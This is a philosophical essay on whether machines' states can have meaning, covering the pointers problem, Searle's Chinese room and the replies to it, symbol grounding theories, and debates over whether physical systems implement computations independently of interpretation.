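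John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the same gap exists even when the model doesn't change. People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, rather than raw sensory signals. These things are *latent variables*, quantities that a model contains but nobody observes directly. People also care about the real values of these variables, not their own estimates, since someone who wants her friends to be happy wouldn't settle for being deceived into thinking they are. But if she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as getting what she wants. The *pointers problem* is to say which things in the world, if any, a model's latent variables correspond to, and what makes them correspond.

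Wentworth notes that behaviour isn't enough to determine an agent's goals. A man may care about the happiness of strangers his actions will never affect, and none of his choices will show that he cares. An AI that tries to help him will inherit his mistakes if it uses his model of the world, but his goals may not be defined outside that model.

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables correspond to something in the world. For example, trees form a repeating pattern, so examining one teaches you about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this. The suggestion resembles Lewis's appeal to natural properties and has a similar weakness, since *plant* and *oak* are useful patterns too. The pointers problem is the content-determination question applied to goals. Formal methods for ascribing beliefs and goals do not resolve it.

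### Realist and instrumentalist readings

A realist about beliefs and goals holds that whether an attribution is true does not depend on whether it is useful. An instrumentalist treats attributions as tools for prediction. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's essay, interprets him as denying that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Dennett himself calls his view a "milder sort of realism". He accepts that two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good and better than any others, and that no fact would then decide between them. But he holds that it is an objective fact that they are equally good, and that each describes a real pattern.

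The formal work supports this up to a point. Whether a machine can be consistently interpreted in a given way is a mathematical fact about it, and the machine that rolls a die cannot be interpreted as learning. But several interpretations can be consistent, and for the coin counter there may be no answer as to which is correct, since the interpretation with varying stakes predicts exactly the same ticket purchases as the first. Dennett thought radically different interpretations of a human being were a negligible possibility in practice, because people do so many different things. That is plausible for radical differences, but it is harder to rule out interpretations that differ slightly about what someone believes and compensate by differing about how much she cares.

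A realist can look for more facts inside the machine. Suppose one counter works out the probability of heads from its counts and compares the result with a price stored in a separate register. A second counter checks whether 7 times the number of heads, minus 13 times the number of tails, is more than 6. Both buy the same tickets. In the first, an engineer could change the stored price to 0.6, and the machine would now buy a ticket after 20 heads and 12 tails, which it would not have done before. This is what one would expect if she had changed its goal and left its beliefs alone. The second has no part she could change to alter the price without also altering the belief.

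The two counters are believers to the same degree by Dennett's test, because the same attributions predict both equally well. He considers it a separate empirical question whether a matching pattern inside the system produces the pattern in its behaviour, and warns against assuming that it must. Ku's proposal treats the inner pattern as part of having a belief, so it can distinguish the two counters. Dennett's test is enough for predicting tickets, but the inner pattern matters for predicting what will happen when someone repairs, retrains or damages the machine. A realist therefore has good reason to say that only the first counter has a belief and a goal as separate states.

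## Whether running a program is enough for meaning

Someone could do the coin counter's work with pencil and paper. She would receive a cross or a circle for each toss and follow instructions about crosses and circles to decide when to write a mark, without knowing that the circles stood for tails or that her mark triggered the purchase of a ticket. John Searle used a case like this to argue that running a program is never enough for intentionality.

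### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that answer questions about stories. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written one that used stored information about restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though this wasn't stated in the story. Searle objected to *strong AI*, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the stories and that its program explains how people understand them, but not to using such programs to test psychological theories.

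Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't even tell from Japanese. He then gets two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and returning certain symbols. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and they call the symbols he returns his answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions in English about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

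Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room. He is more careful about strong AI's second claim. He admits he hasn't disproved the idea that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation, and says only that nobody has given a reason to believe it.

### The systems reply

The man is only one part of a system that also contains the rules, the Chinese texts and his scrap paper. According to the *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese although the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the texts and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word refers to hamburgers.

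This answer assumes that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does, but parts of people can do things that the people themselves can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's example of parts of the brain that solve tensor equations so that someone can catch a cricket ball. David Cole adds that if people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. So if running the program produces someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, and we can't learn what that person understands by asking Searle.

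Searle also objects that people believe the system understands only because it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that the systems reply doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese, but his own argument doesn't show that nothing does. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, reasonably concludes that Searle's opponents must explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

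### The robot reply

Schank's computer never had any contact with hamburgers. The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can find hamburgers and pick them up. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation isn't enough, since they add causal relations with the world. He then argues that adding them makes no difference. If he did the computer's work inside the robot, some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know that, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

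The robot reply does make this concession, and many of Searle's critics accept it. His second point is weaker, because it assumes that the camera can give the symbols content only if someone inside the robot knows about the camera. Causal theorists reject this assumption, as they do in the interpreter regress. Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of causal connection, and had wrongly inferred that no causal connection would be the right sort. Fodor also admitted that nobody knew what the right sort was. The robot reply therefore survives Searle's answer, but it doesn't explain what would make the robot's state about hamburgers rather than the patterns they produce in its camera.

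### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. If she understands the story, it seems that the computer must too. Searle replaces the computer with a man who turns valves in a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The system produces the correct Chinese answers, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and simulating photosynthesis doesn't make sugar. In Searle's view, simulating the brain likewise copies the pattern of its firings but not its causal power to produce intentional states.

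In the original Chinese room, Searle could report that he understood nothing. The man who works the valves in the water-pipe version can't report whether the pipes understand, so the argument rests on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand anything. Paul and Patricia Churchland distrust such intuitions. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. That conclusion is wrong because visible light has a far higher frequency than a hand can produce. Our intuition about a system of pipes as complex as a brain may be just as misleading.

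Searle's comparison with rainstorms doesn't settle the matter either, because although a simulated storm isn't wet, a simulated adding machine gives the same sums as a real one. The comparison works only if understanding is like wetness, whereas his opponents think it depends on how a system's states affect one another. Searle allows that Martians made of different materials might have intentionality, and says that only empirical research could show which materials have the necessary powers. But he doesn't say what these powers are, so nobody could test whether a computer has them.

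Zenon Pylyshyn described a case in which surgeons replace the cells of a person's brain one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She goes on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, at some stage she presumably stops meaning anything by her words. Her meaning could fade gradually, so the case doesn't refute Searle, but it does require him to say that she could lose all understanding without any change in what she says or does.

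### Syntax and semantics

In 1984 Searle put the argument in a form that doesn't mention the room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or *syntactic*.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or *semantics*.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

A process is syntactic in this sense if it depends only on the shapes of symbols and not on what they mean. Premise 2 is not in dispute here. Searle supports premise 3 with the Chinese room, but formal logic supports it better. Logicians lay down symbols and rules for manipulating them, then assign meanings separately. Putnam's permutations show that they can assign quite different meanings without changing any rules. William Rapaport rejects premise 3, holding that a system understands words if it links them in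 the right way to further symbols that serve as its concepts. But a permutation could reinterpret those further symbols too.

Premise 1 is true of a program as a set of instructions. But a computer running a program is a physical machine with causes and effects, and David Chalmers uses a parody to argue that Searle overlooks this. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, cakes are crumbly, and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false because a cook who follows a recipe uses flour and an oven.

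Searle has a partial defence. A recipe specifies its ingredients, but a program can run on almost anything, including water pipes or, in an example he takes from Joseph Weizenbaum, small stones and a roll of toilet paper. If content depends on something that only some of these systems have, then running the program doesn't guarantee content. (He later argued that even whether a system runs a program depends on an observer.)

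This defence supports a claim about programs, which is easy to confuse with a much stronger claim about computers:

- Running a particular program is not, by itself, enough to give a system states with content.
- No computer that runs a program can have states with content.

Even if running a program isn't enough to give a computer's states content, they could still get content from something else. A banknote's design isn't enough to make a piece of paper money, since a forger can copy it exactly, but some paper with that design is money. Searle himself says that people run any number of programs and can think, so he can't hold that running a program rules out having content. Yet he also says that any intentionality computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. To reach that conclusion, he needs the further premise that computers have nothing else that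 could give their states content.

Theories that base content on causes, history or use deny this further premise. Suppose one computer runs the thermostat's program in a house while another runs the same program on wheat prices. A causal theorist can say that one has a state about temperature and the other a state about prices, because different things cause them. A historical theorist will ask what selection or learning favoured each state for doing, and a use theorist will ask whether the state controls a boiler or a purchase. All three agree with Searle that the program alone doesn't determine the content, but they allow a computer's states to have content if they have the right causes, history or uses.

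These theories may still deny content to many actual computers. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding with them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's account would apparently allow a machine to have beliefs if it had the right learning history. Searle rejects such theories because he connects intentionality with consciousness, but the Chinese room argument gives no independent reason to reject them.

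### Acquiring meaning without wanting to

Müller argues that a mind that was only a computer could never acquire meaningful symbols. If it computes with symbols that already have meaning, those meanings must be innate, since it couldn't think before it had them. If its symbols are meaningless, it has no beliefs, desires or attention with which to give them meaning. He thinks it would need these because the word "gold" is causally connected to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to gold, and only a speaker's intention to refer to the metal picks out the right connection.

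On this view, Searle's thought experiment credits the computer with more than it has. The man in the room understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language, and may even want to learn it. A purely syntactic system has no such knowledge or desires. Müller suggests that desire may be what it lacks, and that desire isn't computational.

This shows at most that a system without desires can't *decide* what its symbols refer to. That would prevent the system from acquiring meaning only if meaning had to come from such a decision, and Lewis and defenders of teleosemantics both deny that it does. The bacterium that evolved to track sugar never intended its molecule to stand for anything. Müller could reply that words are different from molecules in a cell, which is plausible for the word "gold", but the first meaningful states needn't have been words.

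### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of symbols leads only to more strings, so the learner cannot get their meanings from the dictionary alone. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language, because cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages using their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a *first* language, even with all of Chinese literature to study, a claim that bears on today's language models.

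*Grounding* is whatever connects symbols to the things they are about. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Searle's argument is aimed at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic AI, and Harnad is hopeful about solving it. His proposed solution has three stages:

1. The system forms *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses. By comparing them, it can judge how alike two views of a horse are.
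2. It forms *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback, and the system could then respond to horses with the name "horse".
3. It combines names into *symbolic representations*. If "horse" and "stripes" are already grounded, it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes.

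Someone who knew horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition "a horse with stripes". The word "zebra" would inherit its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and a large vocabulary could grow from a small grounded one in the same way.

This offers a way out of the dictionary because it connects some words to things other than words. But the disjunction problem remains. If the network is never shown a mule during training and then calls every mule a horse, Harnad's three stages don't determine whether it is making mistakes or whether its word "horse" means *horse or mule*.

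Harnad discusses a similar case, in which people have so far applied the word "gold" only to fool's gold. He says "gold" would still be the right word for what they had been *trying* to pick out. This is sensible for people, but it makes the word's meaning depend on an aim, and his theory doesn't explain how a system comes to have one.

It is also unclear why the middle stage needs a neural network. Harnad concedes in a footnote that if a simulated network can do everything a real one can, then network models are just a special kind of symbolic program. In that case, "horse" is grounded by its connection with horses through the camera, whether or not the program that makes the connection is a network.

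### Meaning from action

Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a stricter standard, which they call the *zero semantic commitment condition*. A solution must not assume that the agent has any meanings built in, or that it gets them from someone who already understands. The agent may have sensors, algorithms and other resources, as long as these aren't already semantic. They reviewed eight proposals and concluded that all fail. They argue that Harnad's fails because a network that learns from labelled examples depends on whoever chose the examples and supplied the feedback. A network that learns without labels still needs built-in biases, and someone has to check whether the patterns it finds make sense.

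Their own proposal is *action-based semantics*. Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, describe a robot that moves around a laboratory and consists of two connected machines. The first senses and acts, and each kind of action puts it into a particular internal state. Turns of 15 and 30 degrees to the left might both produce the same state. The second machine reads this state, attaches an arbitrary symbol to it, and uses the same symbol whenever the state recurs. If *e* is an interaction between the robot and its environment, then

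state = *f*(*e*) and symbol = *g*(*f*(*e*)).

At first, the meaning of a symbol is just the internal state that goes with the action. The robot's goals don't affect it, so the symbol for a left turn means the same whether the robot turned to avoid a wall or at random. Taddeo and Floridi add an evolutionary story in which the environment rewards robots that keep their pairings of symbols and states stable. Later, robots exchange symbols about things like approaching predators. Robots that respond correctly, for example by hiding, are more likely to survive, and a shared vocabulary develops.

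Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, objects that without goals the robot isn't trying to do anything, and nothing it does can count as success or failure. He argues that it is then like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Floridi agrees involves no meaning. But if the robot does have goals, Müller argues, it breaks the condition as Floridi applies it to rival proposals, because Floridi faults those proposals for building in a standard of success.

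Suppose the robot's motors run as they do for a left turn, but its wheels slip on a polished floor and it slides straight ahead. The first machine enters its usual state for a left turn, and the second produces the usual symbol. If the symbol means the internal state, it is correct. It is wrong only if it was *supposed* to correspond to actual turns, and neither *f* nor *g* determines what it was supposed to correspond to. Müller is therefore right that a symbol cannot be wrong if its meaning does not depend on a purpose.

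He goes too far in saying that no solution can meet the condition. He himself accepts that plants have goals without semantics, so a goal isn't in itself a semantic resource. If selection gave the robots' symbols a function, no one with prior understanding had to supply it. Taddeo and Floridi could keep their condition as worded and let their evolutionary story provide the standard of correctness. They would then have to give up the claim that meaning starts out free of purpose, and their proposal would become a version of teleosemantics.

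### Which problem to solve

Müller thinks that people who discuss symbol grounding have several different problems in mind, and that some aren't worth solving, such as how to get meaning in a system that has no goals. He distinguishes two others by analogy with Chalmers's hard and easy problems of consciousness. The *hard problem* of grounding is how physics gives rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding. The *easy problem* is how to explain meaning's function and the abilities that go with it, and how to reproduce them in artificial agents. He considers only the easy problem urgent, and would leave it to cognitive science.

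The distinction helps explain why philosophers and engineers disagree about progress. Luc Steels announced in 2008 that robots had already solved the grounding problem. In the kind of game he used, one robot names an object that both can see, and the other must find it by trial and error. Over many rounds, they develop shared words. Müller replies that these robots are still purely syntactic devices and that people decide what counts as successful communication. This is an objection if Steels meant to answer Searle, but Müller lists the same work among existing answers to the easy problem.

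Müller's division leaves it unclear where the question of content belongs. Two robots might sort animals in exactly the same way even though "horse" means *horse* for one and *horse or mule* for the other, because selection favoured their words for different reasons. We couldn't tell the robots apart by reproducing their behaviour, and the difference needn't involve experience. The question belongs to the easy problem only if the "function" of meaning includes what a word is supposed to do as well as what it does. Even then, an engineer who has built a robot that calls a mule a horse would have to find out whether the robot has made a mistake.

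## Whether a machine computes independently of how it is described

In the Chinese room argument, Searle took for granted that the computer runs its program. He later questioned this, claiming that a physical system runs a program only relative to someone who interprets it as running one. If he is right, computation can't give a machine's states their meaning. The interpreter has to think of the machine's voltages as standing for numbers or symbols, and that thought already has content, so the interpreter regress starts again.

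*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The interpretation maps described earlier assigned beliefs to a machine whose states and update rule were already given. A theory of implementation has to explain what makes it true that a physical system has those states and follows that rule.

### The simple mapping account

An abstract computation consists of formal states and rules about which state follows which. The simplest kind is a *finite-state automaton* without inputs, in which each state determines the next. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, and alternate between them.

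In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) spells out what Putnam seems to have required for implementation. A system implements an automaton during some period if there is a function *f* from its physical states to formal states such that, whenever the system is in a physical state *p* during that period, this causes it to go into a state *q* for which the automaton's rules take *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*). For example, a car's blinking indicator light implements the two-state automaton that alternates between A and B if *f* maps the light's "on" state to A and its "off" state to B.

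This account doesn't restrict which physical states *f* may group together. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary object implements every automaton without inputs. His construction, applied to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, has four steps:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing electromagnetic and gravitational signals always reach it from outside.
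2. Let *s*₁ be the set of all the total states it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
3. Define *a* as being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and *b* as being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. Let *f* assign A to *a* and B to *b*. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton's rules require.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. One works out on paper which states the automaton would go through and assigns them, in order, to the rock's states in successive minutes. Searle argued similarly, but in less detail, that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word-processing program.

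Putnam argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that would produce the same behaviour. He didn't claim that a rock implements such automata, since it lacks the inputs and outputs of a calculator or a person. His argument, if correct, would still be a problem for anyone who hopes to find content in a machine's inner workings. Of the two ticket-buying counters described earlier, only one stores a price in a separate register. On Putnam's view, both would implement the same automata, so their internal computations could not make it true that only one has a separate belief and goal.

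Some people object that *a* and *b* aren't real physical states but arbitrary collections of them. Lewis's natural properties would support this objection. Chalmers doesn't rely on it, because he doubts there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock only happens to go through the right sequence. To implement an automaton, a system must meet a stronger condition: *if* it were in a state corresponding to A, it *would* go into one corresponding to B, however it got into the first state. The rock fails this test in two ways. If a gust of wind had cooled it at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. And if the automaton also has states C and D that aren't used in this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched the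 rock only to one run of the automaton, known as a *trace*, and not to the automaton itself.

Chalmers then shows that a slightly richer object passes the test. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We map the clock's successive states to A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Then if the object had been in a C state, it would have gone into a D state. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, since each state can lead to only one other.

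Adding inputs only partly solves the problem. If a device also records every input it receives, each possible history of inputs puts it into a different state, and we can map that state to whatever state the automaton would be in after the same inputs. Suppose a program works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the answer. A device that has a dial, records its inputs, always outputs 0 and does nothing else also implements that program. Chalmers admits that this is counterintuitive.

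His solution is to use automata whose states have parts. The state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of substates, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the rules specify how each substate depends on the earlier substates and inputs. To implement it, a system must have a separate physical region for each substate, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require for every combination of substates. An adding machine with one part for each column of digits meets this condition. If someone changed only the digit in the tens column, the machine would produce a correspondingly different sum. A rock has no parts that would respond like this. Searle's wall fails for the same reason, since no region of it would change as WordStar's memory would if someone deleted a word.

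A few false implementations remain possible in principle. If every part of a system recorded the whole previous state of every part, a mapping could again assign substates arbitrarily. But a system with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers would like to exclude even these systems, perhaps by requiring that one uniform mechanism produce each kind of transition, but he leaves the details open. His account may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory don't keep each item of data in a fixed region.

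In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, Bishop argues against the view that running the right program makes a system conscious. His argument uses a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop claims only that, over a finite period, any open system goes through one particular run of an automaton. It seems odd that what someone experiences now should depend on transitions that never happen. Tim Maudlin had raised a similar doubt in 1989, when he asked whether blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could remove the system's experience.

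This objection is weaker for content. A stopped clock and a working clock both show three at three o'clock, but only the working one carries information about the time, because it would have shown something else at four. Nearly every theory of content considered so far depends on what a system would do or has done in other circumstances.

### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks and walls, but they allow a system to implement several computations at once. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) gives a simple example from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues. An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, and its output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts.

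| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 5 V means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the fourth column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. In the last column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. Both readings satisfy Chalmers's conditions because both correctly describe what the gate would do for every combination of inputs.

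These readings differ only in their names for the two voltages. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes a device for which the readings also group the voltages differently. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If 1 means any voltage above 5, the device is an AND gate. If 1 means any voltage above 2.5, it is an OR gate.

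Shagrir combines this device with another that computes AND on both groupings. Four devices in a row, alternating between the two kinds, compute AND four times if 1 means more than 5 volts. If 1 means more than 2.5 volts, the same row computes AND, OR, AND, OR. An engineer could in principle build a machine of any size this way, and it would implement two different computations of equal complexity. Shagrir uses this to argue against the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, since one machine might then have two minds. Chalmers accepts this possibility and compares it to one computer running two AI programs.

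Shagrir does not claim that every system has such a double. Bishop and Nasuto also note that more complex systems have fewer consistent alternative readings, though they think some always remain.

### What could decide between AND and OR

Suppose a factory press comes down only while the operator holds two buttons. Each button, while held, sends 5 volts to a gate, and the press comes down when the gate's output is 5 volts. An engineer would call this an AND gate. Now suppose an identical gate connects two smoke detectors to a fire alarm. Each detector sends 5 volts while the air is clear and 0 volts when there is smoke, and the alarm rings when the gate's output drops to 0. The alarm rings if either detector finds smoke, so the engineer would say this gate computes OR.

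One could therefore say that what a system computes depends on what its states represent. On this view, the gate in the press computes AND because 5 volts there represents a pressed button. This is circular if what a state represents depends in turn on what the system computes. The circle is avoidable if the content has another source. A detector's output, for example, might be about smoke because the detector's function is to respond to smoke. The gate's output can then inherit this content and be about smoke near *either* detector. But on this view, computation only combines existing contents.

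Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* defines computation without reference to representational content. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises it as the view that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating certain vehicles according to rules. The rules are *medium-independent*, meaning they could apply equally to voltages, water levels or anything else with enough distinguishable states. On this account, the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the grouping of physical states into types of digit depends on which differences the mechanism responds to.

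If this is right, the press and the alarm contain gates that perform the same computation, and "AND" and "OR" describe it in two notations. Which computation Shagrir's device performs would then depend on the rest of the machine. If the part that receives the device's output switches at 5 volts, 1 volt and 3 volts count as the same digit, but if it switches at 2.5 volts, they count as different digits. A machine might contain parts of both kinds, and it would then really perform both computations.

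Bishop and Nasuto object that a mechanism with a single evolved role still supports several incompatible computational descriptions. Natural selection favours mechanisms that do something useful, they say, but doesn't determine how to describe them. But the AND and OR readings of the simple gate are compatible, since both give the same voltages, just as 300 metres and 984 feet give the same height for a hill. The objection is stronger if it concerns content. Nothing in the gate makes its output about smoke, and the mechanistic account can treat computation as objective only because it leaves out what the output is about.

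### Egan and Kirchhoff on idealised models

Egan's adding machine, described earlier, computes addition because its physical states map to numbers in the right way. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, applies the same view to vision. According to the neuroscientist David Marr, the early visual system finds edges by computing

∇²(*G* ∗ *I*),

where *I* is the brightness at each point of the image. Combining *I* with the function *G* blurs the image slightly, which removes stray specks, and the operator ∇², called the Laplacian, picks out abrupt changes in what is left. Egan holds that this describes a real property of the visual system, namely the causal organisation that lets an animal detect edges.

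When the system's inputs and outputs map to numbers in this way, one can say they represent those numbers. Egan calls this *mathematical content* and regards it as "a trivial consequence" of saying that the system computes the function. Content about edges belongs to a *gloss* rather than to the computation. Scientists add the gloss to connect the mathematics with what the animal can do. A device that applied the same formula to a map of sea temperatures would have the same mathematical content but need a different gloss.

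Egan can say that the gate computes both AND and OR, since its causal organisation maps to both. She would have to say something similar about a pocket calculator. If we read every numeral as standing for the next number up, so that "2" means 3, the calculator takes *x* and *y* to *x* + *y* − 1 instead of adding them. Both descriptions are true on Egan's account. Mathematical content is therefore easy to have, but it doesn't explain how anything comes to be about edges or smoke.

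In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that Egan "confuses the map with the territory", or the model with the brain. Marr's formula assumes that brightness varies smoothly and without noise, that the blurring function extends infinitely in every direction, and that the calculation is infinitely precise. No group of neurons meets these conditions. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff compares the formula to the ideal gas law, which treats the forces between molecules as zero. The law is useful, but nobody concludes from it that molecules in real gases don't affect one another. Kirchhoff thinks neuroscientists make this kind of mistake when they conclude that the brain computes Marr's function. He makes the same charge against Piccinini, who attributes rule-governed transitions to the nervous system although, in Kirchhoff's view, all the rules belong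 to the scientist's model.

Egan replies that every theory leaves things out, and that an idealised model can still be approximately true of the brain. She adds that laptops are noisy too, so Kirchhoff's argument would show that laptops don't compute.

Kirchhoff denies this in a reply to Corey Maley, another critic of the book. A laptop can't compute Marr's function exactly, but it can compute it to any finite precision we choose, and Kirchhoff thinks this allows for physical computers. He still rejects the claim that nervous systems compute Marr's function, because the formula is idealised, and he holds that computational models give us no evidence that nervous systems compute at all. But if an approximation is good enough for a laptop, we can't conclude that neurons don't compute an approximation too just because the formula is idealised. The dispute is then about how closely neurons follow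 the formula when their inputs change, which experiments can investigate.

Kirchhoff also objects to the word "interpretable". Egan says that a calculator computes addition if we can interpret its causal organisation as adding. Kirchhoff replies that being interpretable in some way doesn't make the interpretation true, and Egan asks what more there could be to adding than having such an organisation. Egan's argument is stronger, provided that "interpretable" is as strict as Chalmers's conditions. The calculator's organisation can match addition even when nobody is interpreting it.

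### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, defends a more radical view, on which nothing computes without a conscious being to interpret it. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wants to show that running a program could never make a machine conscious. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A physical system implements a computation only under a mapping *f* from its physical states to abstract states.
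2. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, but a computation uses a finite set of symbols, so *f* must treat many different physical states as the same symbol.
3. Nothing in the physics determines which set of symbols to use.
4. The abstract states are concepts, and only a being with experiences can have concepts.
5. The mapping therefore depends on an experiencing agent, whom Lerchner calls the *mapmaker*.
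6. Since computation presupposes experience, it can't produce experience.

To support step 3, he imagines a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret the voltages, the series represents a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices. He accepts that a transistor may settle at 5 volts by itself, which he calls *discretization*. But he thinks only a mapmaker can take the further step of treating 5 volts as the symbol "1", which he calls *alphabetization*.

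Lerchner's argument for step 4 is that people form the concept *red* by extracting what many experiences of red have in common. A clustering program might sort pictures by colour, but he says it finds only a dense region in a space of data. He thinks this region isn't a concept without the experience of red.

### Whether grouping states takes experience

Ma and Kanai reply that Lerchner conflates several ways of describing a system. They agree that labels such as "melody" or "1" depend on the interpreter. But a scientist also has to divide the system into variables and decide which changes to consider, and these choices can be wrong. An engineer can rename 5 volts from "1" to "0" without changing any of her predictions, but if she treats two connected wires as independent, she will wrongly predict what happens when she changes the voltage on one of them.

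Someone who has settled the variables and the possible interventions can then ask how finely to distinguish the system's states. Ma and Kanai mention a measure called *effective information*. It is higher when the state one puts a system into better predicts the next state. On this measure, the system's own behaviour determines which level of detail is best.

The melody example concerns only one series of voltages. A tape could reproduce all the voltages a calculator goes through when it adds 2 and 3. But if someone changed the 3 to a 4 partway through, only the calculator would produce 6.

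Ma and Kanai admit that their conclusion is conditional. They have no rule, based on the system alone, for drawing its boundary or choosing which interventions to consider, and different measures may favour different levels of detail. They anticipate the objection that choosing a set of interventions is just choosing another alphabet, and reply that choosing an alphabet can't lead to false predictions.

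Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against mechanistic accounts on different grounds. They argue that if a brain and a chip perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either of them, so it must be an abstract type to which both belong. Someone, they say, has to decide which systems belong to that type. People do have to decide which types to talk about, but a system can belong to a type without anyone deciding that it does, just as two stones can have the same mass before anyone weighs them.

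Even if computation always requires a grouping of physical states, it doesn't follow that the grouping requires an experiencer. Lerchner points out that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation. If the next transistor switches at 3 volts, the change makes practically no difference to that transistor either, so the circuit itself responds to both voltages in the same way. An engineer designed it to do so, but it continues to do so without her. Nerve cells group their inputs without a designer, since, as Ma and Kanai note, they either fire or don't.

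Lerchner would call this discretization and insist that a symbol also needs a meaning. Piccinini and Chalmers deny that computation needs meaningful symbols. Even if they are wrong, Lerchner still has to show that meaning requires experience, which is step 4. His example of *red* favours his case because the concept is closely tied to how red things look. It is much less obvious which experiences the concept of a prime number is extracted from, or why a gate's two voltages should need a concept. Teleosemanticists assign content to the frog's state *R* without first settling whether frogs experience anything.

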